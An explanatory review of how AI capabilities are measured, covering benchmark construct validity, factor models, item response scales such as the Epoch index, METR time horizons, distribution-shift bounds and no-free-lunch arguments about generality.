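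The reviewers were less critical of the papers' conclusions, judging the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. If that is right, the problems come from loose definitions and test items chosen for convenience, or from other people quoting the score without the definition.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other demands (such as a strict answer format) from affecting the score, choose items that represent the full range of relevant tasks, and explain what they have reused from older datasets. They should also check whether models have seen the questions in training, report statistical uncertainty, study the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

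They apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and find it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. They are more cautious about using it to measure logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension. They suggest rating how much each problem depends on each skill.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference. It also examines only what papers reported. A benchmark with no significance test and a vague definition may still measure what its makers intended, but readers have no way of knowing.

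### Placing "reasoning" in a network

Desai and colleagues could compare benchmarks with the same label, but they couldn't check the results against a theory of how reasoning should relate to knowledge, because the benchmarks' makers hadn't given one. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should state such a theory before they write any test items. A nomological network, an idea from the 1955 paper, is a set of stated relations among an ability, other abilities and things people can observe. On this view, a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from these relations.

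Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, prefers this approach to two rivals. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for language models, because researchers who study their inner workings have mostly traced narrow behaviours, such as addition, and nothing as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in deciding what reasoning is.

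For reasoning, the proposal would work as follows.

1. Researchers write down the network. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities above them and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is a broad ability, connected to tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. The network also contains predictions, for example that reasoning scores will rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
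2. They build a benchmark for each narrow task and check its content, its agreement with other benchmarks of the same task, and its power to predict outcomes.
3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, and test whether its correlations with other abilities, across many models, match the predictions.
4. If they don't match, the researchers revise the benchmarks or the network.

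The last step is difficult because researchers can't tell from a mismatch alone which of the two is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their design is still immature. Suppose researchers predict that reasoning and knowledge are distinct, then get the results that Desai and colleagues got. They could blame the tests, or conclude that the two abilities are separate in people but not in language models. Unless they say in advance what result would make them change the network, they can keep it whatever the results. Even so, they learn more from a written prediction that fails than from a label that nobody could have contradicted.

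Ilić and Gignac (2024) had earlier tried to sort the tests on a large leaderboard under the abilities in the human theory, but could not find an acceptable fit. They instead found a general factor that affected every test, and called it "Artificial General Ability".

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, suspected that such a factor mostly reflects the size of the models. The usual statistical method for finding hidden abilities assumes that

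x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of test scores, f is its level on each hidden ability, L records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error peculiar to the test. Kearns made two changes. The abilities in f now depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and test scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, starting from the score that guessing would earn. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks.

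With the usual method, a single general factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and larger models scored higher on it. With both changes, three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The third mattered most on tasks that require tracking changes over many steps, and was mostly present in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for model size.

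That conclusion goes further than the results. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and it split the variation almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved two indices that reward a good fit and penalize complexity, though the version without it fitted the data slightly more closely.

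Kearns then used the estimated abilities to predict scores on each group of questions from the other 18, fitting the predictions on the weaker 80% of models and testing them on the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that assumes no test-specific error and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The new method beat the rival on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one group, about the order of events in time, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages. The thesis shows how to test a claim about abilities with numerical predictions, but because all 19 groups come from one benchmark with one answer format, it hasn't yet shown that the estimated abilities extend to other kinds of task.

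### Breadth in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that we should stop looking for a hidden ability. They separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence. Generality is the aim of building systems that do well across many tasks, stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to master, and realism is the belief that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They keep generality and reject the other two. They argue partly from criterion validity, since models that do well on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, are not reliably the ones that people prefer in conversation or that do best at practical tasks such as extracting names from text.

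They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a task distribution:

E(M) = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the task distribution. The definition requires no theory of reasoning or intelligence. It may be all that matters to a buyer who wants a model to make bookings, contest bills and check expenses.

An average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only on the hardest tasks and another only on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a measure of reliability. They plot success against difficulty, calculate the spread, S, of a system's successes along the difficulty axis, and use 1/S as a direct measure of generality. Used alone, this score can fall when a system improves. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond, S² equals H³/12. Doubling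 H makes S 2.8 times as large and lowers the generality score by almost two-thirds, although the system can still do everything it did before. The measure also requires a single scale of difficulty for all tasks, which does not yet exist.

To show that generality doesn't depend on the other assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in stability prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The engineer who believes in realism looks for a common "athletic intelligence", which can't satisfy the conflicting demands of the three sports. The engineer who aims for generality trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds.

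But that engineer knew polo was on the list. If someone now asks for a swimming robot, the engineer is in the same position as the colleague who left out polo. The example shows that preparing for three sports is better than preparing for two, but not how to decide which sports belong in Q. A robot that is good with a racket will look far more general if the list also includes tennis and squash.

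Dhar and colleagues accept that evaluators must specify "a diverse and representative sample of tasks". They also offer a proof that testing on more tasks gives a better estimate, with an error that shrinks as the number of tasks and the number of items per task grow. The last step of the proof doesn't follow. An earlier line correctly includes an error term that depends only on the number of tasks, but the final formula makes that term shrink with the number of items as well. Suppose a system's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average over a random sample of 25 tasks then has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 points, even with a million items per task.

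That calculation also assumes that the tasks are random draws from Q. Tasks chosen ad hoc aren't random draws, and adding more of them doesn't remove the bias and may not add much breadth. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in the same order, ten of each may provide far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Raji and colleagues, who called presenting any benchmark as general-purpose "ultimately dangerous and deceptive."

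Measuring breadth avoids one kind of overclaiming, because a developer who reports an average over named tasks makes no claim about a hidden ability. But the choice of tasks matters as much as before, because it now determines what "general" means. The maker of a general AI system also has nothing like the airline's records to base Q on.

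## Can results from different benchmarks be put on one scale?

An average over named tasks, like the one Dhar and colleagues recommend, can only compare systems that have done the same tasks. People who set school examinations have a similar problem, because not every pupil answers the same questions. Many of them use item response theory, a family of statistical methods that use one set of answers to estimate both how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are. AI researchers now use it to compare systems that have taken different benchmarks.

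### Ability minus difficulty

An item response model gives every system an ability and every item a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance that a system gets an item right depends on the gap between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = slope × (ability − difficulty)

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope controls how fast the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. A system whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance if the slope is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3.

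The same formula can describe a whole benchmark, with the percentage of items passed in place of the chance of success. If every slope is 1, a system with ability 2 has an expected score of 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1, because the gap is 1. A system with ability 1 has an expected score of 88% on a benchmark of difficulty −1, because the gap is 2, so it scores higher than the first system despite its lower ability.

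Evaluators see only the scores, so they have to estimate the systems' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from them. A program starts with arbitrary values for both, calculates the scores those values imply, and keeps adjusting the values to bring the calculated scores closer to the real ones. A benchmark gets a high difficulty estimate if systems that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it, and a system gets a high ability estimate if it does well on benchmarks that most other systems fail.

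To compare two systems that took different tests, we need a link between the tests, such as a third system that took both. In the earlier example, A scored 76% on a mostly easy test and B scored 63.5% on a mostly hard one. Suppose a system C, slightly weaker than A, scored 70% on A's test and 35% on B's. With a slope of 1, C's scores correspond to gaps between ability and difficulty of 0.85 and −0.62, so B's test is 1.47 units harder. If we set the difficulty of A's test to 0, we can calculate each system's ability from its score.

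| System | Score | Gap | Difficulty of its test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| B | 63.5% | 0.55 | 1.47 | 2.02 |

B comes out ahead, which is correct because it was better on both easy and hard items. The formula also predicts that A would score 42% on B's test and B would score 88% on A's. The true figures in the example were 41% and 86%.

This comparison depends entirely on C. Suppose C's developer had trained it on material resembling B's test and raised its score there to 60%. B's test would then look only 0.44 units harder than A's, B's estimated ability would drop to 1.00, and A would rank above B, although neither had changed. In a real dataset, many systems link the tests, so one specially prepared system distorts the results less. But uneven preparation is common among language models, as Zhang and colleagues found when they gave 61 of them equal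 practice.

### Stitching 38 benchmarks together

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The benchmarks range from old tests of predicting a missing word to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. To make sure the benchmarks overlapped, the researchers dropped any model with fewer than four scores. They work at Epoch AI, a research group, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and whose models appear in the ranking.

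They used each benchmark's overall percentage because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual items. This makes the results depend somewhat arbitrarily on which benchmarks are included. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its weight without adding any new information.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an ability of 2 isn't twice an ability of 1, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

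On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. No single benchmark could have shown this trend over the whole period, because the earliest models would all score 0% on a hard benchmark like FrontierMath and the latest would all get nearly perfect scores on an easy one like WinoGrande.

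Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the pace of progress. In their best fit, progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the doubling they required to count as a detection. But their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data in which progress was steady. Epoch AI has since found acceleration on three measures of capability, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have focused their training.

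Epoch AI continues the scale as its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which applies the method to a growing collection of results and uses more convenient numbers. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a statistical change that gives the index better-justified margins of error.

### Hours of human work

An ability of 2.65 means little to an airline manager. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The system itself typically works several times faster than the person.

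The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* goes roughly like this.

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one success in an hour and another in four hours would give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks.
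3. The AI agent tries every task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Reviewers look through suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is 2^(α/β). If α = 3, β = 0.5 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The agent would have a 73% chance on a 16-minute task and a 27% chance on a 256-minute task. Its 80% horizon would be about nine minutes.

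According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the longest time horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Its November 2026 update found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

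Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where they warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had been running out of difficult tasks for some time. Cotra gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon in February was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, it is hard to tell at what task length the model's success rate falls to 50%. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

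The November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which are harder to score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on software tasks with automatic checks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles work that calls for judgment.

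### Is an hour always the same amount of difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. When tested on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, their version predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used.

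They also calculated the systems' abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched the horizons from METR's method, and matched them more closely than the improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability, as item response theory defines it, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Tasks that take people the same time can also differ greatly in difficulty for the same system. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. If only human time and ability mattered, a system's repeated attempts at a task should all have had the same outcome in about 60%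 of cases, but they did in 83%. Many of the results therefore depend on something about the match between system and task that neither human time nor ability measures.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend looks solid. The horizons themselves are less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, changing Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 5 or 28. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a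 possibility that remains untested.

For very long tasks, human time may stop being a good measure of difficulty. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could divide them among a thousand people. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that most month-long software projects can be divided too. If such a project is a bundle of shorter tasks, a team of agents that can reliably do 80 hours' work might be able to finish projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

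The largest differences are between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. One system could have a horizon of a day for programming and a few minutes for something else. In some domains the measure doesn't work. METR found that human time was a poor guide to whether AI systems succeeded at tasks that involve understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results from another group for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where success depends little on human time, a horizon can grow enormously with hardly any change in the chance of success.

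### How much does one number explain?

Both scales reduce a system to a single number. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe an AI system's abilities, and that they used one for simplicity. The main argument for their choice is that it works surprisingly well.

Ho and colleagues compared the scores implied by their formula with the real ones. The formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Greg Burnham analyzed almost the same data, looking for independent patterns behind the scores without assuming that there was only one. Two patterns explained most of the variation, and the first was roughly the ability that Ho and colleagues measure. Kearns found a similar result with the usual statistical method, in which a general factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation.

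A stronger piece of evidence is that the two scales agree, since one comes mostly from exam-style benchmarks and the other from timed software tasks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the AI models with known time horizons to find a formula linking ability to horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

They checked it on the other 40% and report that ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 the formula gives about three hours, not far from the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured. Most single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well. Among the 18 with enough data, the median benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average.

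A general factor is real in the sense that a system's results on one set of tests are very informative about its results on others, but this does not make it a single underlying ability. The data cover several years of rapid progress, and almost any two skills will rise together in a sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones. Comparing the scores with a formula fitted to those same scores is also a fairly weak test. The result depends on the statistical method too, since the dominant factor in the Kearns thesis split up once the method allowed for the S-shape of test scores.

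The single number is least useful for choosing between the leading systems. In the Rosetta Stone data, the top ten AI models were within about 0.2 units of one another, a difference of at most five percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Specialization can easily matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Burnham called the second pattern in the scores "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A single index doesn't show this pattern, which a company would need to know about if it wanted an assistant to read scanned hotel invoices.

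The factor is also general only across the benchmarks that went into it. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and note that benchmarks in general are far from covering the full range of economically useful work. Epoch AI has since tested its own index against such work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

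### Tasks that have no place on the scale yet

A new benchmark's difficulty can't be estimated on the Epoch scale until several systems have taken it, and the first estimates are poor if nearly all of them fail. With a slope of 1, a score of 1% puts a system 4.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 2% puts it 3.9 units below. That one-point difference, which could come from one lucky answer in a hundred, changes the estimated difficulty by more than a year's worth of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates also shift whenever new systems are added, which is one reason some researchers prefer to rate an item's demands on scales that don't depend on which systems were tested.

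Human time has an advantage as a scale because a person can do a task before any AI system has tried it. Suppose an experienced clerk takes 40 minutes to contest a hotel bill in Portuguese. An evaluator could then estimate an assistant's chance of success from the curve METR fitted to its results on tasks of different lengths. But those were software tasks, so the estimate is only right if the dispute is as hard for the assistant as a 40-minute programming job.

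The people METR times are also new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day, while the clerk knows the hotel, the customer and the company's previous disputes. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the work as a whole than when automatic tests check it.

One comparison suggests that the gap could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for everyday research work inside OpenAI and Google, based on the companies' own data, with horizons that people had extrapolated from the Epoch index to METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation. The formula linking the two scales is exponential, so an error of half a unit in ability multiplies the horizon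 by more than six. The rest would have to come from differences between the companies' work and METR's tasks, and neither scale includes a term for those differences.

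## Why is it so hard to test for a task nobody anticipated?

If evaluators could test a system on a random sample of the work it will do, the success rate on the sample would be a good forecast of the success rate in use, however hard or strange the tasks were. They wouldn't need a common scale of difficulty. An airline can come close to this with a booking assistant, because next month's requests will mostly resemble last month's. But customers will think of many uses for a general assistant only after they have it, so its maker can't sample those uses beforehand.

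### Three hundred successes

Suppose the airline draws 300 requests at random from its records and the assistant completes them all. The airline can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a system that fails on 1% of requests would complete 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The assistant may still fail occasionally, since a system that fails on one request in a thousand would pass the same test about three times in four. In general, if a system completes n randomly drawn requests without a failure, its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with the same 95% confidence.

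This calculation works without a theory of planning or intelligence, but only if the 300 requests are independent random draws from the same distribution of tasks the assistant will meet in use.

If the two distributions differ and we know by how much, the test can still support a weaker forecast. One measure of the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tasks in common. The tasks on which the assistant fails are one such set, so if they make up at most 1% of the tested distribution and the distance is 0.1, they make up at most 1% + 10% = 11% of the tasks in use.

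*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves the same kind of bound for software that screens documents for AI-written text. The rate of mistaken alerts after a shift is at most the old limit plus the distance. The paper adds that calculating this bound requires a justified upper limit on the distance, which a small sample of new documents doesn't provide if the documents could be of any kind.

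The 11% is a worst case, in which the assistant fails at everything that has become more common. If it handles the new requests as well as the old ones, its failure rate will stay near 1%. The test gives no evidence about requests it didn't include, and making it longer hardly helps. With 3,000 successes in a row, the first part of the bound falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the total only from 11% to 10.1%.

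Evaluators can estimate the distance between the tasks in a test and the tasks in use when they have both. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a method in which evaluators fix a list of categories in advance, sample tasks from the test and from use, and take half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's shares of the two samples.

| Kind of request | Share of test | Share in use | Difference |
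|---|---|---|---|
| New booking | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Change to a booking | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Refund | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Hotel dispute | 0% | 10% | 10 |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the estimated distance is 0.1, without allowing for sampling error. The method misses differences within a category. If the tested changes all concerned dates and the changes in use all concern passengers' names, the estimate won't reflect that difference. The method also needs a sample of tasks from use, which nobody can collect for requests that customers haven't made yet.

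Dhar and colleagues say one advantage of measuring breadth is that evaluators can add new tasks as they emerge. This keeps a test current, but evaluators can add a task only after it has appeared, and by then some system has already succeeded or failed at it.

### Oatmeal, and why a good record isn't enough

A long record of success can't justify a forecast without some claim about which tasks come next. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s.

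*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates these theorems with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. The other 127 possible rules have the same distribution of mistakes, even perverse ones such as expecting the opposite of the previous day's result. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average.

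Wolpert's theorems extend this to learning in general. If every possible problem gets equal weight, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their training data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that this doesn't mean that real problems are equally likely. The useful result is the formula behind the theorems, which in simplified form is

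expected performance = sum over all problems f of P(f) × performance on f

P(f), the probability of meeting problem f, does not depend on the algorithm. An algorithm does well if it performs best on the problems most likely to come up, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with the distribution.

The theorems apply to evaluators as well as to the systems they test, because an evaluator also learns from past cases and makes predictions about new ones. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design algorithms for a series of search problems. Smith's have usually done better, but among all the logically possible continuations, there are as many in which Jones's start to win as in which Smith's keep winning. A buyer who picks an AI model because it leads a leaderboard is likewise predicting that the past winner will keep winning. By the same count, a buyer who always picked the model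 with the worst test results would do as well as one who picked the best.

Wolpert concludes that people who trust test results rely on an assumption about the world, and says that nobody has yet stated it formally. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) applies the point to language models. For basic arithmetic, developers can anticipate the questions and train for them. Other questions differ from the training data in ways nobody can foresee, and without an assumption about those questions, there are no grounds for calling one trained model better than another.

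Could we learn the missing assumption from experience, by looking at how tasks have changed in the past? Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that the same problem returns one level up. They start with an unknown rule that assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each number from 0 to 18. We have seen it send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. But 19¹⁶ rules fit the three observations, and for each possible answer from 0 to 18, exactly 19¹⁵ of them give that answer. For example, the rule

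x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

fits all three observations and sends 0 to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues then treat each whole task as a single observation. The history of tasks becomes a sequence to extrapolate, and the count comes out the same way. However many tasks we have seen, equally many possible histories continue with each possible next task.

### What the usual reply has to assume

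The usual reply is that real tasks aren't spread evenly over all the logically possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Nearly all possible data look like random noise, and at most one string of bits in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string. But when the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real sets of photographs and in tables of data from many fields, most sets of labels shrank considerably.

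Neural networks also seem to favour simple patterns. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables, including one about airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the labels well, even though the "images" had no spatial structure. In another, GPT-3 strongly preferred number sequences that a short formula could produce, and the larger, better versions did so even more. Language models that hadn't been trained showed the same preference. If simple patterns are common in the world and networks favour them, it is not surprising that one kind of network can learn so many different tasks.

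Sterkenburg and Grünwald attack the even distribution more directly. It describes a world where nobody can learn from experience, and they argue that Wolpert has given no reason to believe we live in one. They accept the weaker conclusion that any algorithm that learns from data alone will do badly in some situation where another would do well. So every such algorithm is biased towards some kinds of problem, and its users need a reason to think the bias suits their problem.

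Wolpert accepts that real problems may be unevenly distributed but argues that this alone doesn't show that our algorithm will do well, because the distribution could favour a different one. An evaluator who appeals to the uneven distribution must therefore also assume that future tasks will resemble the tested ones in whatever respects made the system succeed.

Simplicity doesn't guarantee that. Flight bookings and hotel disputes both have structure, but an assistant may have learned only the structure of bookings. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish their question from the question of how a trained model handles out-of-distribution cases. They explain why one learner can master many kinds of problem when it has examples of each, but an unanticipated task may come with no examples. The reply also doesn't provide a number to replace the 0.1 in the airline's calculation.

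Ebtekar and colleagues offer the most ambitious defence of a preference for simplicity. They use Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program for predicting the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In their version, the programs can look up all the information we already have, so a program counts as short if it needs little code beyond that information. They prove that a rival method can do substantially better only if its code already contains extra information about the data to come. This gives a principled reason to expect that patterns we can describe briefly, given what we know, will continue. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, and the preference for short programs still comes from outside the data, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. Wolpert had made that objection to earlier work of this kind.

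The assumption that the future will resemble the past is more reasonable for some forecasts than for others. An airline that expects next year's bookings to resemble this year's can point to records and the reasons people fly. A developer who expects an assistant to handle whatever people ask of it next year has to make the same assumption about tasks nobody can describe.

### How small a shift can break a general system?

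Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this dependence on the task distribution into the definition of artificial general intelligence. A system A is general only relative to the family of tasks it might get (T), the distribution of those tasks (μ), the measure of performance (Π), and the budget (B), including computing power, time, practice and the use of tools. Majumdar writes this as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). The definition has nine requirements. One is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set score on all but a small allowed fraction of tasks drawn from μ. Others require it to learn new tasks with limited practice, benefit from experience with earlier tasks, and judge how likely it is to succeed.

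Generality therefore depends on μ, the distribution of tasks. A system that does well on one task and badly on another can pass if μ includes only the first task and fail if it includes only the second. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution can't be better than the system's score on its worst task. By this standard, OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as a step towards artificial general intelligence is incomplete until the company states which tasks it means and how common they are.

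Majumdar makes the more alarming claim that "arbitrarily small" shifts in the task distribution can destroy a system's generality. Such shifts can introduce what the paper calls cliff sets, which are sets of tasks on which performance collapses. The proof takes any task the system fails at and mixes it into the distribution with weight η. The failure rate is then at least η, so the system no longer meets the breadth requirement if η is larger than the allowed failure rate.

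With an allowed rate of 5%, the proof therefore needs a shift of more than 0.05, which isn't arbitrarily small. The stronger claim can't hold in general because, by the airline's bound, a shift can raise the failure rate by at most its own size. If a system fails at 1% of tasks and the limit is 5%, no shift smaller than 0.04 can push it over. Arbitrarily small shifts are enough only if the system is already exactly at the limit, or if the limit is zero.

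The paper's theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. According to the theorem, a system isn't robust if some permitted change to the tasks would hurt its performance on any share of them, however small. The proof works only if the robustness requirement allows no exceptions. If a change hurts performance on 1% of tasks and the requirement allows up to 5%, the system still meets the requirement.

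A small shift can do great damage that a failure rate doesn't measure. A shift of 0.001 adds at most one failure per thousand tasks. But if each of those failures costs €1 million, say because the assistant deletes a company's records, the average cost per task can rise by €1,000.

"Small" can also mean that each task changes only slightly. Suppose an airline renames one button on its website. Every booking now takes place in a slightly different environment, and none of the old task-environments remains. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, so the bound allows the failure rate to rise to 100%. An assistant that relied on the old name could fail every time. Majumdar mentions a different distance that takes account of how much each task has changed, but the proof about cliff sets doesn't use it. That distance would require a way to measure how different two tasks are, which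 is one of the things Thórisson and colleagues want from a task theory.

Cliff sets matter most when people look for them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After practice equivalent to 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it within days. Players had reason to repeat any strategy that worked, so the distribution of games shifted away from those the system had practised and towards its weaknesses.

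### Can a program certify that a system is general?

Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is general. The argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that covers any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can examine the code of every other program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property. The basic obstacle is that a program may run forever, and nobody can tell by waiting whether it is about to stop.

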